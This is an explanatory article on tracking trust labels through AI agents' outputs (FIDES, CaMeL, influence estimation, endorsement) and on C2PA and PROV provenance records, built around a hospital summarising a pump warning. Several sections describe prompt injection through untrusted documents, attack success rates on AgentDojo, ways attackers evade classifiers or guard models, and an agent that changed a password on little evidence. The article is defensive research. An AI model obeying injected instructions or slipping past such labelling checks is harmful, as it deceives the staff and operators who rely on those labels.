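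The rule may mark a sentence as untrusted when no untrusted source influenced it, but it won't mark a sentence as trusted when an untrusted document in the context did. Duplicate sources, which can distort leave-one-out scores, don't affect it. This guarantee holds only if the input labels are correct and the software labels everything that enters the context.

This labelling also covers only text that the agent produces. Denning gives the example of a program that sets b to 0 only if a is 0. If b started at some other value and hasn't changed, an observer learns that a isn't 0, although the program copied nothing. Suppose the assistant files a report on batch 8 unless a forum post says the fault is fixed. A false post could prevent the report, leaving no text to carry the label U. Costa and colleagues accept this kind of gap because closing it would rule out too many useful actions.

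The model's weights have no label. FIDES treats the model as trusted, so if the context held only the notice and the log, the sentence about alarms would get the label T even though it appears in neither. Labelling the weights U would make every output untrusted, because every output depends on them, and the label would no longer distinguish one output from another.

A trusted label doesn't make a summary accurate either. If the model reads only the notice and writes "Batch 7 overheats", dropping the notice's "may", the text is still labelled trusted. Costa and colleagues say that models make mistakes even when all their data is trusted. Biba used "integrity" more generally to mean that a system keeps to some standard, whether or not the standard is good.

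### Label creep

As an agent reads more, its outputs become more likely to be labelled untrusted. If each of n inputs independently has a probability p of being untrusted, the output is labelled trusted with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With 20 inputs and a 5% chance for each, that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

| Inputs | Output still trusted if 5% of inputs are untrusted | If 1% are untrusted |
|---|---|---|
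| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

To keep 90% of its 20-input summaries trusted, the hospital would need each input to have only about a 0.5% chance of being untrusted. Reusing summaries makes the problem worse, because a shift report made from three such summaries with no inputs in common depends on 60 documents. If each document had a 5% chance of being untrusted, the report would be trusted about 5% of the time. A nurse who sees "untrusted" on nearly every text will probably stop paying attention to the label.

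Labelling an output by its least trusted input can cause label creep. In 1977, Biba warned that careless reading could leave every program and every piece of data at the lowest integrity level. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls the problem label explosion, where every piece of data ends up labelled "everything". According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), there is still no generally accepted way to track labels more precisely through a language model.

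Dividing the work among several agents helps a little. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of tasks in which agents made tool calls and passed the results to one another. Their labels marked sensitive rather than untrusted data, but spread in the same way. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

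Layout mattered because an agent that relays a message also picks up its label. With five agents and 4 sensitive calls out of 20, sending everything through a central agent raised the share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct communication. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the spread. Using more agents did too, but a fully connected system has 10 links to monitor with 5 agents and 190 with 20. Even the best layout couldn't prevent label creep. The simulation involved no language models, so the exact percentages may not apply to real agents.

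### Keeping untrusted text out of the conversation

The full version of FIDES is designed to keep the conversation from becoming untrusted. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation's, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the planner's model only the variable's name. It does this for each field separately, so the model might see an email's date but not its text.

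The model can still use the variable. If the nurse asks the assistant to forward the forum post to the maintenance team, the model can put the variable's name in the message, and the software inserts the post when it sends the email. The request to send the email is trusted, but the post's text keeps the label U. A policy can require a trusted request and a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted message.

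When the agent needs to know what the variable contains, it can ask a second, quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable, whose label is the join of the labels on the conversation and on everything the quarantined model read. The planner's model can also open a variable itself, but then the conversation takes on that variable's label.

FIDES can also restrict the second model's answer, for example to yes or no, or to one item from a fixed list. The label then records the answer's type as well as its trust level. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among eight options carries at most three, which leaves little room for hidden instructions. A policy may therefore let the agent act on such an answer even though it came from untrusted text.

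A short answer can still be false. If the assistant asks whether the post reports a problem with batch 8, "yes" is accurate even if the poster made the problem up. But if it asks whether the hospital should stop using batch 8, a malicious poster can mislead it through a yes-or-no answer alone.

With these tools, the assistant could write a trusted summary of the notice and the log, then insert the forum post as a separate, untrusted passage. It couldn't write "Batches 7 and 8 overheat" as trusted text, because it wouldn't have read the post. The quarantined model could write that sentence, but the result would be untrusted.

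Costa and colleagues mention that rerunning the model on fewer inputs could also justify a less restrictive label, but they don't use that method.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in a simulated office workspace, travel service, bank and Slack messaging service. They used two OpenAI models that are now old, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1.

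For consequential tools, such as those that send money or change a password, the policy required a trusted request but ignored the labels on the arguments. Tools that send messages could also run in an untrusted conversation if every recipient was allowed to read the contents and there was no untrusted link. Adding people to a calendar event required both a trusted request and permitted readers.

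The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it. The middle column is for the basic algorithm, which uses one label for the whole conversation.

| Tasks | No policy checks | Basic algorithm with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace, o1 | 70% | 48% | 65% |
| Travel, o1 | 82% | 75% | 68% |
| Banking, o1 | 96% | 38% | 56% |
| Slack, o1 | 88% | 17% | 54% |
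| Average, o1 | 84% | 44% | 61% |
| Average, GPT-4o | 84% | 42% | 50% |

The basic rule roughly halved the number of completed tasks, and FIDES recovered some of the loss, except in travel. Many travel tools were allowed to run in untrusted conversations anyway, so hiding data brought little benefit, and the models sometimes handled the variables badly. Many of the banking failures were intended, because some tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is supposed to prevent when the file is untrusted.

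In the tests with attacks, which used GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES when neither had policy checks. With the checks, the researchers counted no successful attacks on either, partly because they had labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A hospital would have to label its data without knowing where the next attack will come from. The researchers also left out restricted answers, which they considered unnecessary for most of these tasks, so the results don't show how well restricted answers work.

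An output can be labelled trusted even when the model had little information to base it on. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden in variables, so the model saw little more than dates and amounts. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The policy allowed this because the conversation was still trusted.

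The checks may hinder agents less than the table suggests. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that real agents often ask a person before they do anything consequential. With labels, an agent needs to ask only when an action would break the policy, rather than every time. They built a version of FIDES whose model is given the labels and policies and can plan around them. On AgentDojo, it completed up to 9% more tasks without human approval than FIDES did, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall.

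Costa and colleagues treat replies as inconsequential, and the policies in these experiments apply only to tools. At the hospital, the reply may be the most consequential step, because a nurse might take a pump out of use after reading it. The hospital could display the label next to the pump text, or add a policy that blocks untrusted replies. That policy would keep the nurse from receiving any of the pump text, even the parts that came from the signed notice and the hospital's own log.

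## Giving an output a narrower label

The hospital could show the nurse more text if it could justify a narrower label, meaning one that names fewer sources or marks the text as more trusted. It could get one by running the model again on fewer inputs, labeling each value separately, estimating which inputs mattered, or having someone check the text. These methods differ in how much the label still guarantees.

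### Running the model again on fewer inputs

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, drop the labels of inputs that an answer doesn't need. With only two labels, trusted and untrusted, the method works like this:

1. The model answers from the full context.
2. The software removes every untrusted document and computes how probable the same answer would have been without them.
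3. If the answer remains nearly as probable, the model writes a new answer from the trusted documents alone.
4. The user receives the new answer, labelled trusted. If the probability fell too far in step 2, the output stays untrusted.

"Nearly as probable" refers to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. For an answer whose m tokens have probabilities p₁ to pₘ:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(−1/m)

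If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. The software accepts the smaller context if perplexity rises by no more than a chosen limit, which was 0.2 in one experiment.

Step 3 is needed even though the original answer has already passed the test, because an average can hide a large change in one word. Suppose a summary has 30 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, so its perplexity is 1.11. The forum post's confident tone led the model to write "overheat" instead of "may overheat", and without the post the probability of that token would fall to 0.01. Perplexity would rise only to 1.29, which is within the limit. If the hospital kept the original text and labelled it trusted, the label would be false, because the post had led the model to leave out "may".

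*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that other signals have the same problem as perplexity. An input can decide an output even when the model gives it almost no attention, when small changes to it have almost no effect, or when deleting it changes nothing because the context contains a copy. So none of these signals can prove that an input had no influence.

A new answer avoids the problem because the post isn't in the context when the model writes it. Errors or hidden instructions may still lead the software to misidentify which documents the answer needs, but neither can put the post's content into the new text. A mistake in step 2 can instead make the answer incomplete. If the software wrongly marks the forum post as unnecessary for the pump text, the nurse gets a trusted summary that leaves out batch 8.

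Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on two sizes of Llama 2, an older model family. In 20 short agent conversations where a trusted label was possible, the method gave that label to the smaller model's output in 17 cases and the larger model's in 19. Asking the models which documents mattered worked in 9 and 16 cases, respectively. The new answers matched the reference answers about as well as the originals had. In 20 other conversations, the answer needed the untrusted document, and removing it lowered the match by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

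News articles were harder. The researchers paired real articles with fake ones and had GPT-4 write questions about them. A narrower label was possible for 647 of the questions. The smaller model found it for 57% of these and the larger one for 39%. Of the labels the method narrowed, 19% to 23% left out a source that the reference answer needed.

The method also works with lists of sources, but it then has many more labels to try. A question with 14 documents, each with its own label, has 16,384 possible combinations. The search starts with the full list and abandons a branch as soon as perplexity rises too much. It found exactly the right combinations for 86% of 64 questions about invented personal records. In this test and the one on news, the researchers made the task easier by giving the software the reference answer instead of the model's own.

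### The choice of documents

The guarantee covers the wording of the new answer, but not the choice of documents used to produce it. The software made that choice by examining an earlier answer that the model wrote with the forum post in its context.

With two labels, the post can affect only whether the nurse receives the trusted version or the untrusted one. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that an attacker could add distracting material so that no output gets a better label.

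If each source has its own label, the post can also cause another source to be dropped. Suppose the post leads the model to write only about overheating and omit the two replaced pumps. The software finds that the manufacturer's notice alone is enough for this answer, so it drops both the post and the hospital log. The new answer gets the label {manufacturer}. All its information about the pumps may well come from the notice, but the log was dropped because of the anonymous user's post.

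The hospital can close this gap by choosing the documents before the model reads any of them. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the search is unnecessary if the desired label is known in advance. They also compare their method with secure multi-execution, an older technique that runs a program once for each level of trust. Similarly, the assistant could always write two summaries, one from the notice and the log and another from all three inputs. The nurse would get both every time, so the post couldn't influence which one she saw.

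### One label for each value

A conversation has a single label because everything in it can affect the model's next response. Ordinary code, however, can keep its inputs separate. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which uses this separation to protect agents. Before seeing any untrusted data, a model turns the user's request into a short program. An interpreter then runs the program, records the sources of each value, and checks a policy before each tool call.

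For the pumps, a program of this kind might look like this:

```
notice  = get_notice("P-40")
post    = search_forum("P-40")
log     = get_log("P-40")
count   = count_replaced(log)
summary = ask_model("Summarize these", notice, post, log)
```

| Value | Sources | Label |
|---|---|---|
| notice | Manufacturer | Trusted |
| post | Forum user | Untrusted |
| log | Hospital | Trusted |
| count | Hospital | Trusted |
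| summary | Manufacturer, forum user, hospital | Untrusted |

The number of replaced pumps is trusted because the program computed it from the log alone. With one label for the whole conversation, it would be untrusted. Hidden instructions in the post can't change the label because the model wrote the program before the software fetched the post.

This guarantee depends on the interpreter catching every way that one value can affect another. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the programs use a restricted form of Python and inherit features that make strong guarantees difficult, such as using errors to control what a program does next. If a badly formatted forum post caused an error and stopped the program before it counted the pumps, the post would have affected the result without supplying any data. The paper recommends a dedicated language with simple conditions and loops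 that must end.

The benefit is lost on the last line of the program, where the notice, the post and the log enter the same language model call. CaMeL treats the model as a black box, so the interpreter can't track the three inputs separately within the call and labels the summary with the sources of all three.

Finer labels on the inputs wouldn't help with this step. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses labelling text by message, by role or by the website it came from, and notes that token boundaries don't determine which pieces of text should share a label. Even if the hospital labelled every word of the three inputs, the model would still produce "Batches 7 and 8 overheat" in a single call that took all three as input.

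The program could skip the call and place the values side by side, with the manufacturer's words under one heading and the forum user's under another. Each value would keep its own label, but the nurse would have to combine them herself.

### Estimating which inputs mattered

The hospital might prefer to keep the merged summary and estimate which inputs affected it. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, do this for agents' tool calls with a system called NeuroTaint. It examines logs after the agent has finished, and its records carry over from one session to the next. When text from a source might have reached a sensitive tool call, such as an email, NeuroTaint looks for evidence in this order:

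1. **A planted marker.** The software adds a unique string to the source when the agent reads it, then looks for that string in the tool call.
2. **Shared wording.** It measures how much of the source's character sequence also appears in the call.
3. **Similar meaning.** It compares embeddings of the two texts.
4. **Similar meaning in part of the source.** It divides long documents into pieces and compares each one with the call.
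5. **Causal effect.** If nothing matches, a language model judges whether the agent would still have made the call if the source had contained only a neutral placeholder.

The last check can catch a source that changed the agent's decision even if none of the source's words appear in the output. But the judge only predicts what the agent would have done, and Cai and colleagues say its self-reported confidence is not a calibrated probability.

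They tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they designed, half of which included a flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool. It found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. A baseline derived from FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. These results are weak evidence about the original FIDES rule, because the baseline flagged nothing in four of the 20 agent frameworks, whereas the original rule marks everything that follows an untrusted input.

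NeuroTaint's errors matter more to the hospital than its average performance. Ten of the 13 flows it missed depended on similarity of meaning, mostly after repeated paraphrasing. Most of its false alarms came from outputs that shared a topic with the source or that the model could have written from general knowledge. A summary of pump documents could easily cause both kinds of error.

Xu and colleagues' tool, Sightline, estimates each input's influence on an answer from the model's attention. It runs the model once over the recorded prompt and answer and measures how strongly each attention head attends to each input. A model also attends to inputs it doesn't use, so they train a classifier on labelled examples to identify which attention patterns indicate use.

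Sightline also limits how often it misses an input that mattered. The researchers take one used input from each of many labelled groups of programs and sort these inputs' scores. For n groups and a permitted miss rate α, they set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 999 groups and a permitted rate of 1%, that is the tenth-lowest score. A used input from a new group is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the ranking, so it has at most a 1% chance of falling below the threshold.

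The researchers tested this on model calls from 2,103 families of open-source programs, using four models with up to about 8 billion weights. At a permitted miss rate of 1%, Sightline removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels and missed about 1% of the inputs that mattered. The best competing method removed 22% to 38%. When the researchers added two copies of an input to the prompt, Sightline still ranked it above an irrelevant input at least 99% of the time. Deleting one copy ranked it correctly 54% to 69% of the time. On AgentDojo, with a permitted miss rate of 5%, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels, and none of the 34 tool calls that carried out an attack got past the policy.

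Only 12% to 14% of the inputs in the open-source programs had no visible effect on the output, so even a perfect method would leave most labels in place. The results also depend on three language models, which produced the reference labels by judging whether each output reflected each input.

A 1% miss rate is an average over many programs and doesn't bound the risk for any one summary. If a summary draws on 20 sources and each has an independent 1% chance of being missed, its list of sources will be incomplete about 18% of the time, though in practice misses within a program tend to occur together. The 1% rate also holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones. A forum post written to evade the classifier doesn't meet that condition, whereas the basic rule works regardless of who wrote the post.

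### Graded labels

A label could record how much each source contributed, instead of just keeping or dropping each source. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests such graded labels as a research direction but does not test them. The pump text, for example, might carry the label {manufacturer 0.6, forum user 0.3, hospital 0.1}.

*GIF* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, describes Geometric Information Flow (GIF), a measure that could supply the numbers. It estimates how strongly part of an input influences the output. According to Xu and colleagues, it does this by considering very small changes to the input, and the estimate approaches zero when the model is nearly certain of its answer.

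In an example from their proofs, a model chooses between two tokens, and an input value of 1 gives the first token a lead of 20 on the logit scale. A tiny change to the input has almost no effect, since the first token's probability is already close to 1. But if the input changes to −1, the model picks the other token. The input determines the answer, yet its measured influence is almost zero. Likewise, the forum post might make the model almost certain to write "8", which could give the post a score near zero.

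Even with better numbers, someone would have to decide what to allow at each value. If the hospital accepts any text in which the forum user's share is below 0.05, it is using only two labels again, with an unknown error rate. A small share can also matter a great deal, since the user's post may have contributed only the 8 in "batches 7 and 8".

### Raising a label after a check

Sometimes the nurse needs the untrusted part. The hospital can then use endorsement, a deliberate and recorded decision to raise the integrity label of some data after a check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes it as an exception that lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose. A policy has to authorize each exception, and the paper calls doing this securely a longstanding challenge.

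Suppose a technician phones the manufacturer about the forum post and learns that batch 8 contains the same faulty part as batch 7. The technician could then endorse the sentence "Batch 8 of the P-40 may overheat." For the new label to be honest, the hospital would need to record at least the following:

- **The exact text.** A hash would show if someone later removed the "may".
- **The old label and its sources.** The claim still began with a forum post, and deleting that fact would hide it from anyone who later needs to review the decision.
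- **The check.** "Confirmed by phone with the manufacturer's service department" lets a reader judge the evidence, whereas "approved" doesn't.
- **The person and the date.** Someone has to be able to ask the technician what the manufacturer said.
- **The purpose and the limits.** The call may justify inspecting batch 8, but not throwing it away. The endorsement should also lapse if the manufacturer corrects its statement.

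The endorsement covers only this sentence. If the hospital raised the label on the whole pump text, the technician would appear to have checked the claim about alarms too.

A trusted source can also endorse a claim by repeating it. If the manufacturer published its own warning about batch 8, Siddiqui and colleagues' method could produce the claim without the forum post and give it a trusted label. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* stresses that a valid signature on such a warning shouldn't raise a label automatically.

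The model that wrote the pump text shouldn't be the only one to endorse it. If the forum post misled the model once, it can do so again when someone asks whether the text is reliable. The model's verdict would also be an output of the same conversation, so the basic rule would make it untrusted too. If that verdict could raise the text's label, a forum user could get a trusted label by persuading the model to approve the text.

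A separate model is a better check, but it also makes mistakes. Cai and colleagues had other models review the 203 flows that NeuroTaint had flagged and decide which to block. Of the 187 real flows, GPT-4.1-mini let through 61 and Claude Opus 4.6 let through 8. Neither raised a false alarm. Such reviewers can still be useful, but their approval doesn't prove that a flow is safe. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also cites work in which attackers bypassed a model and its guard together.

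The same paper warns that users may approve a request they don't understand. If the technician has to approve every summary, the checks will probably become careless. The hospital could reserve endorsement for claims that would change what staff do, such as a claim that would lead them to take batch 8 out of use.

Applied to the pump text, the four methods would give the nurse the following:

| Method | What she could read | Label | What the label guarantees |
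|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model again | A new summary of the notice and the log, without batch 8 | Trusted | The forum post supplied none of the wording, but may have affected which version she got |
| One label for each value | The number of replaced pumps, and the merged summary | Trusted for the number, untrusted for the summary | The number came only from the log, if the interpreter tracked every dependency |
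| Estimating influence | The original text | Untrusted, unless the software misses the post | At best, an average miss rate on similar cases |
| Endorsement | The checked sentence about batch 8 | Trusted for the recorded purpose | A named person made the recorded check, which may have been wrong |

The sentence about alarms is still a problem, because the model may add it again from its unlabelled weights when rerun on trusted documents. To justify a trusted label, someone would have to check the claim against the pump's manual or test a pump.

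## Who vouches for a summary

The manufacturer signed the statement "may overheat above 35 °C; cause not confirmed". Suppose a nurse takes a batch 7 pump out of use because the assistant wrote "overheat", and the pump turns out to be fine. The manufacturer can point out that it wrote only "may overheat".

Derived content is therefore a new assertion, even when every fact in it comes from a signed document. Someone other than the manufacturer has to take responsibility for the changed words. The hospital can sign the pump text, but a signature alone doesn't show which of several claims the hospital is making.

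| What the signature could mean | Evidence it needs | Who could give it |
|---|---|---|
| This system produced the text | A log of the output, or a signature made as the text leaves the system | The model provider, or the operator if it runs the model itself |
| These inputs were supplied | A hash of everything in the context | The operator of the agent |
| These inputs were used | Reruns with inputs removed, and the settings of the test | Anyone who can rerun the same model |
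| The sources support the text | A comparison of each claim with the source passages | A human reviewer with access to the sources |
| The signer stands behind its truth | Evidence about the pumps | The publisher, here the hospital |

The hospital can show that its assistant wrote the pump text and that it supplied the notice, the post and the log. It can't honestly claim that these sources support the text, because none of them mentions alarms.

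If the hospital rents its model, no single party can confirm all the basic facts. The provider knows what text reached the model, but not whether the supposed notice in it came from the manufacturer. The hospital knows where it got the notice, but must trust the provider about which model ran unless the provider supplies a cryptographic proof.

Vouching for the truth of a text is a commitment as well as a finding. When the hospital vouches for a text, it agrees to answer for mistakes, whether it ran careful tests or none. It may not need the sources. If its technicians have measured a batch 8 pump overheating, the hospital can vouch for that claim even if the forum user made the story up.

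### Repeating a warning and issuing one

Some philosophers of testimony, the study of how people learn from what others tell them, would leave more of the responsibility with the manufacturer. In *Asserting* (1983), Robert Brandom describes a speaker who asserts a claim as committing to justify it if challenged and licensing others to repeat it. Anyone who repeats it can pass challenges back to the original speaker. Tyler Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993) compares testimony with memory, since both can preserve a claim along with whatever justified it.

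By this reasoning, a faithful paraphrase lets the nurse rely on the manufacturer's authority. That seems right in simple cases. If the assistant writes "Batch 7 may overheat at temperatures over 35 °C" and the warning is wrong because the manufacturer misread its thermometer, few people would blame the hospital.

The manufacturer allowed others to repeat its warning, but not to strengthen it. A paraphrase no longer has the manufacturer's authority if the manufacturer could honestly reply, "We didn't claim that." This can happen even with a careful paraphrase, such as "Batch 7 can get too hot once the room passes 35 °C. Nobody has confirmed why." "Can" suggests that the fault is real, whereas "may" leaves open whether it exists. "Nobody" covers every engineer in the world, but the manufacturer may have meant only its own.

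When a hospital paraphrases a manufacturer's warning, the manufacturer has not read the paraphrase and can't answer for it, so someone else must judge whether it is faithful. A nurse who reads even a good paraphrase relies on the manufacturer for the warning and on the hospital for the wording. With an exact quotation, she can check the wording herself, although the hospital still chose where the quotation stops.

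Naming the source changes what the hospital asserts. "The manufacturer warns that batch 7 may overheat" is a claim about the notice, and it stays true even if every pump works perfectly.

US courts make a similar distinction. Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence defines hearsay as a statement made outside the current hearing that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. The notice would be hearsay if a lawyer used it to prove that batch 7 overheats, but not if she used it only to prove that the hospital had received a warning. Courts exclude hearsay, with many exceptions, largely because nobody can cross-examine the original speaker. When one hearsay statement reports another, Rule 805 requires an exception for each layer, so a technician's written account of the notice would need two exceptions.

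These rules fit a model's summary badly because they apply to statements by people. In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for public comment. It would require machine-generated evidence presented without an expert to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. A court would then examine how reliably the model summarizes, which the manufacturer's signature can't establish.

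### Vocabularies for derivation

PROV, a 2013 standard from the web standards body W3C, names the links between a document and its sources. Xexéo (2026) calls it the most important general framework for provenance in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*. PROV describes entities (such as the notice), activities (such as one run of the model) and agents (such as the hospital). Four of its relations matter most here.

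| Relation | Meaning | Pump example |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity made use of an entity | The model run used the notice, the post and the log |
| wasDerivedFrom | One entity was built from another or resulted from changing it | The pump text was derived from the notice |
| wasQuotedFrom | One entity repeats some or all of another | A summary that copies "may overheat above 35 °C" |
| hadPrimarySource | The source's author had direct experience of the topic | The number of replaced pumps, from the staff's log |

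An activity can use an input without its result being derived from that input. The standard's example is a painter who mixes paint but never puts it on the canvas. The hospital can record that the model run used the log, but it needs some evidence that the log influenced the output before it adds "wasDerivedFrom". It should also hesitate to call the forum post a primary source, since nobody knows whether the user who posted it has ever seen a batch 8 pump.

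PROV has no relation for recording that a source supports a claim, so "wasDerivedFrom" applies to a false summary as well as a faithful one. An agent in PROV is responsible for an activity or for the existence of an entity, which doesn't make the agent responsible for whether the entity is true.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, has a more detailed format with built-in signatures. In version 2.3 of its specification, C2PA (2026) calls each statement about a file an assertion. Software lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim. The resulting package is a manifest, also known as a Content Credential.

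The specification allows for both assertions the signer made and assertions its software only gathered when it built the claim. The record can therefore reflect Brandom's distinction between asserting and repeating. For example, the hospital might gather the model's name from the provider without being able to check it.

A manifest also lists actions, such as "created" or "edited", and ingredients, which are the files that went into the result. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains how an ingredient can relate to the new file:

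- **parentOf:** the file started out as this ingredient, and someone then changed it. The manifest must include the action "opened".
- **componentOf:** someone put this ingredient into the file. The manifest must include the action "placed".
- **inputTo:** a computational process, such as an AI model, received this ingredient. No particular action is required.

The hospital could choose parentOf for a lightly reworded notice, but inputTo fits the pump text better. C2PA describes such inputs as "contextual provenance rather than compositional derivation", so the hospital would be claiming only that it supplied them.

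### A record for the pump text

A short record using C2PA's categories, in simplified notation, might look like this:

```
text:         hash of the pump text
action:       created, 7 October 2026, 09:14
source type:  trained algorithmic media
software:     hospital assistant; model name and version
inputTo:      nurse's question      hash
inputTo:      system instructions   hash
inputTo:      manufacturer's notice hash; signature verified
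inputTo:      forum post            hash; saved copy; author unknown
inputTo:      hospital log          hash; signature verified
human review: none
meaning:      "We supplied these inputs. Nobody has checked
               that they support the text."
signed by:    the hospital
```

The line marked "meaning" is a custom field, which C2PA allows. Without it, a reader could mistake the hospital's signature for a guarantee that pumps from batch 8 overheat.

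The source type is a compromise. C2PA uses "trained algorithmic media" for content that a model created entirely, without existing media as its primary inputs, which is an odd description of a text made from three documents. The alternatives are for an existing work that AI has enhanced and for a composite with at least one AI-generated element, and neither fits a merged summary any better.

The record remains valid even though the forum post has no manifest. A validator (software that checks manifests) reports the provenance of such an ingredient as unknown and continues. The hospital's software would have to show the nurse that result, because a mark reading "valid" would also cover the post.

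The nurse also can't use the record to trace the sentence about alarms. C2PA lets a signer list a model's training data as an input, secured with hashes. But the same entry would apply to everything the model writes, so it wouldn't show that the sentence came from another pump's manual.

The nurse's question may contain details about a patient, and C2PA warns that prompts can include personal information. This record therefore stores only a hash of the question.

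C2PA has an optional field for the level of human oversight, with values such as "prompt_guided", but a hospital might want to record more. Xexéo proposes separate entries for how a passage was generated and how someone evaluated it, down to single paragraphs, because a text can be fully traceable and still poorly checked. His position paper uses his own article as the worked example, so it doesn't show whether busy staff would fill in such entries accurately.

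### Attaching the record to plain text

Unlike a PDF or an image file, a plain-text summary has nowhere to store a manifest except in its characters. C2PA added support for plain text in version 2.3. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) describes how it works. Software encodes each byte of the manifest as one of 256 invisible Unicode characters, called variation selectors, and adds these to the text. A person who copies the whole text usually copies the manifest too.

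Version 2.4, published in April 2026, keeps this method. According to the documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library that implements it, the specification allows it only when no other method is feasible. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* lists two other methods in the same version. One is for web pages, and the other puts the manifest in a comment or header block of structured text. The hospital could avoid the invisible characters by showing its summaries on a web page.

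To check plain text, software removes the invisible characters and converts the rest to a standard Unicode form, so that two encodings of the same accented letter give the same hash. It then hashes the result and compares it with the hash in the manifest. The check fails if the words change. If the nurse copies one sentence of the pump text into an email, the hash won't match, even if the manifest is copied too. If another model rewrites the text, the invisible characters will probably disappear, and the hash wouldn't match even if they survived.

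In a paper for the Unicode Technical Committee, Constable and Hadley object to the method on other grounds. The characters are valid, but C2PA's use of them breaks Unicode's requirements for variation selectors, which exist to choose between forms of the character before them. Constable and Hadley concede that the design is unlikely to interfere with searching or displaying text.

### What a signer can leave out

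The hospital decides what goes into its record. If it left out the forum post, the record would still pass verification, and the pump text would appear to come only from signed sources.

In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) tested an omission of this kind on images. They generated 500 pictures with an AI model, added an invisible watermark identifying them as AI-generated, and signed them with two different manifests. One manifest disclosed the AI origin, while the other listed only an edit in a program called PhotoEditor and omitted the source type. The misleading manifest was cryptographically valid, even though the watermark in the same picture contradicted it.

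The researchers used certificates they had issued themselves. A reader who accepts only certificates traceable to C2PA's list of trusted issuers would have reason to reject these, but a signer with an accepted certificate could leave out the same entry.

They also write that the specification permits the omission, because it doesn't require signers to disclose AI origin. C2PA's July paper suggests the rules are stricter. An ordinary manifest must include "created" or "opened", and if AI modified the file, at least one action or ingredient must have a source type that discloses it. The misleading manifest, as published, contains only "edited". The dispute matters less than it seems, because a dishonest signer could add "opened" and still not mention AI.

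Nemecek and colleagues propose checking the manifest against the watermark, which sorted all 3,500 of their test images correctly. That wouldn't help the nurse much, because a watermark can show that a model wrote the pump text, which she already knows, but not that the model had read a forum post.

A critique from April 2026 goes beyond omissions. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 and found that a successful validation does not establish any of the following:

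- **That the key is still good.** Validators don't have to check whether the issuer has revoked a certificate. Nikon revoked one in November 2025 after a photographer used a camera to sign an AI image. Months later, Adobe's validator still accepted the image, while another tool rejected it.
- **When the signer signed.** The signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it.
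- **That the whole file is unchanged.** A signer can exclude parts of a file from the hash. The researchers altered the GPS location in a photo from a Pixel 10 Pro, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning.
- **That another validator would agree.** Tools that C2PA had certified gave contradictory results for the same file.

The reverse can also happen. An image from a pilot project of Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file had not changed. The researchers conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They add that version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions and version 2.4 adopted none.

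C2PA's principles state that the specification should judge only whether provenance data belongs to the file, is correctly formed and is free from tampering, not whether the data is good or bad. C2PA, which has never claimed to certify truth, bases trust on the signer's identity and leaves the reader to decide whether to believe the signer. C2PA (2025) separates its specifications, which set requirements for software, from how companies implement them. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, from the Content Authenticity Initiative, defends the certification programme as a way to make products behave consistently and predictably.

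This is a fair reply to the complaint about omissions, because no signature scheme can make a signer honest, but it is weak on revoked certificates, because if trust depends on who signed, the reader has to know that the key still belongs to that signer. The defence of certification also conflicts with the contradictory results, and Golaszewski and colleagues report that certification relies largely on companies' declarations about their own products.

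### Who answers when a summary is false

Xexéo finds that publishers and professional societies agree that an AI system can't be an author, and that human authors remain responsible and must disclose relevant use of AI. The Committee on Publication Ethics reasons that a tool can't take responsibility for a paper. Brazil's research council, CNPq, adopted a policy in March 2026 that makes authors fully responsible for the final content, including any inaccuracies that an AI tool introduced.

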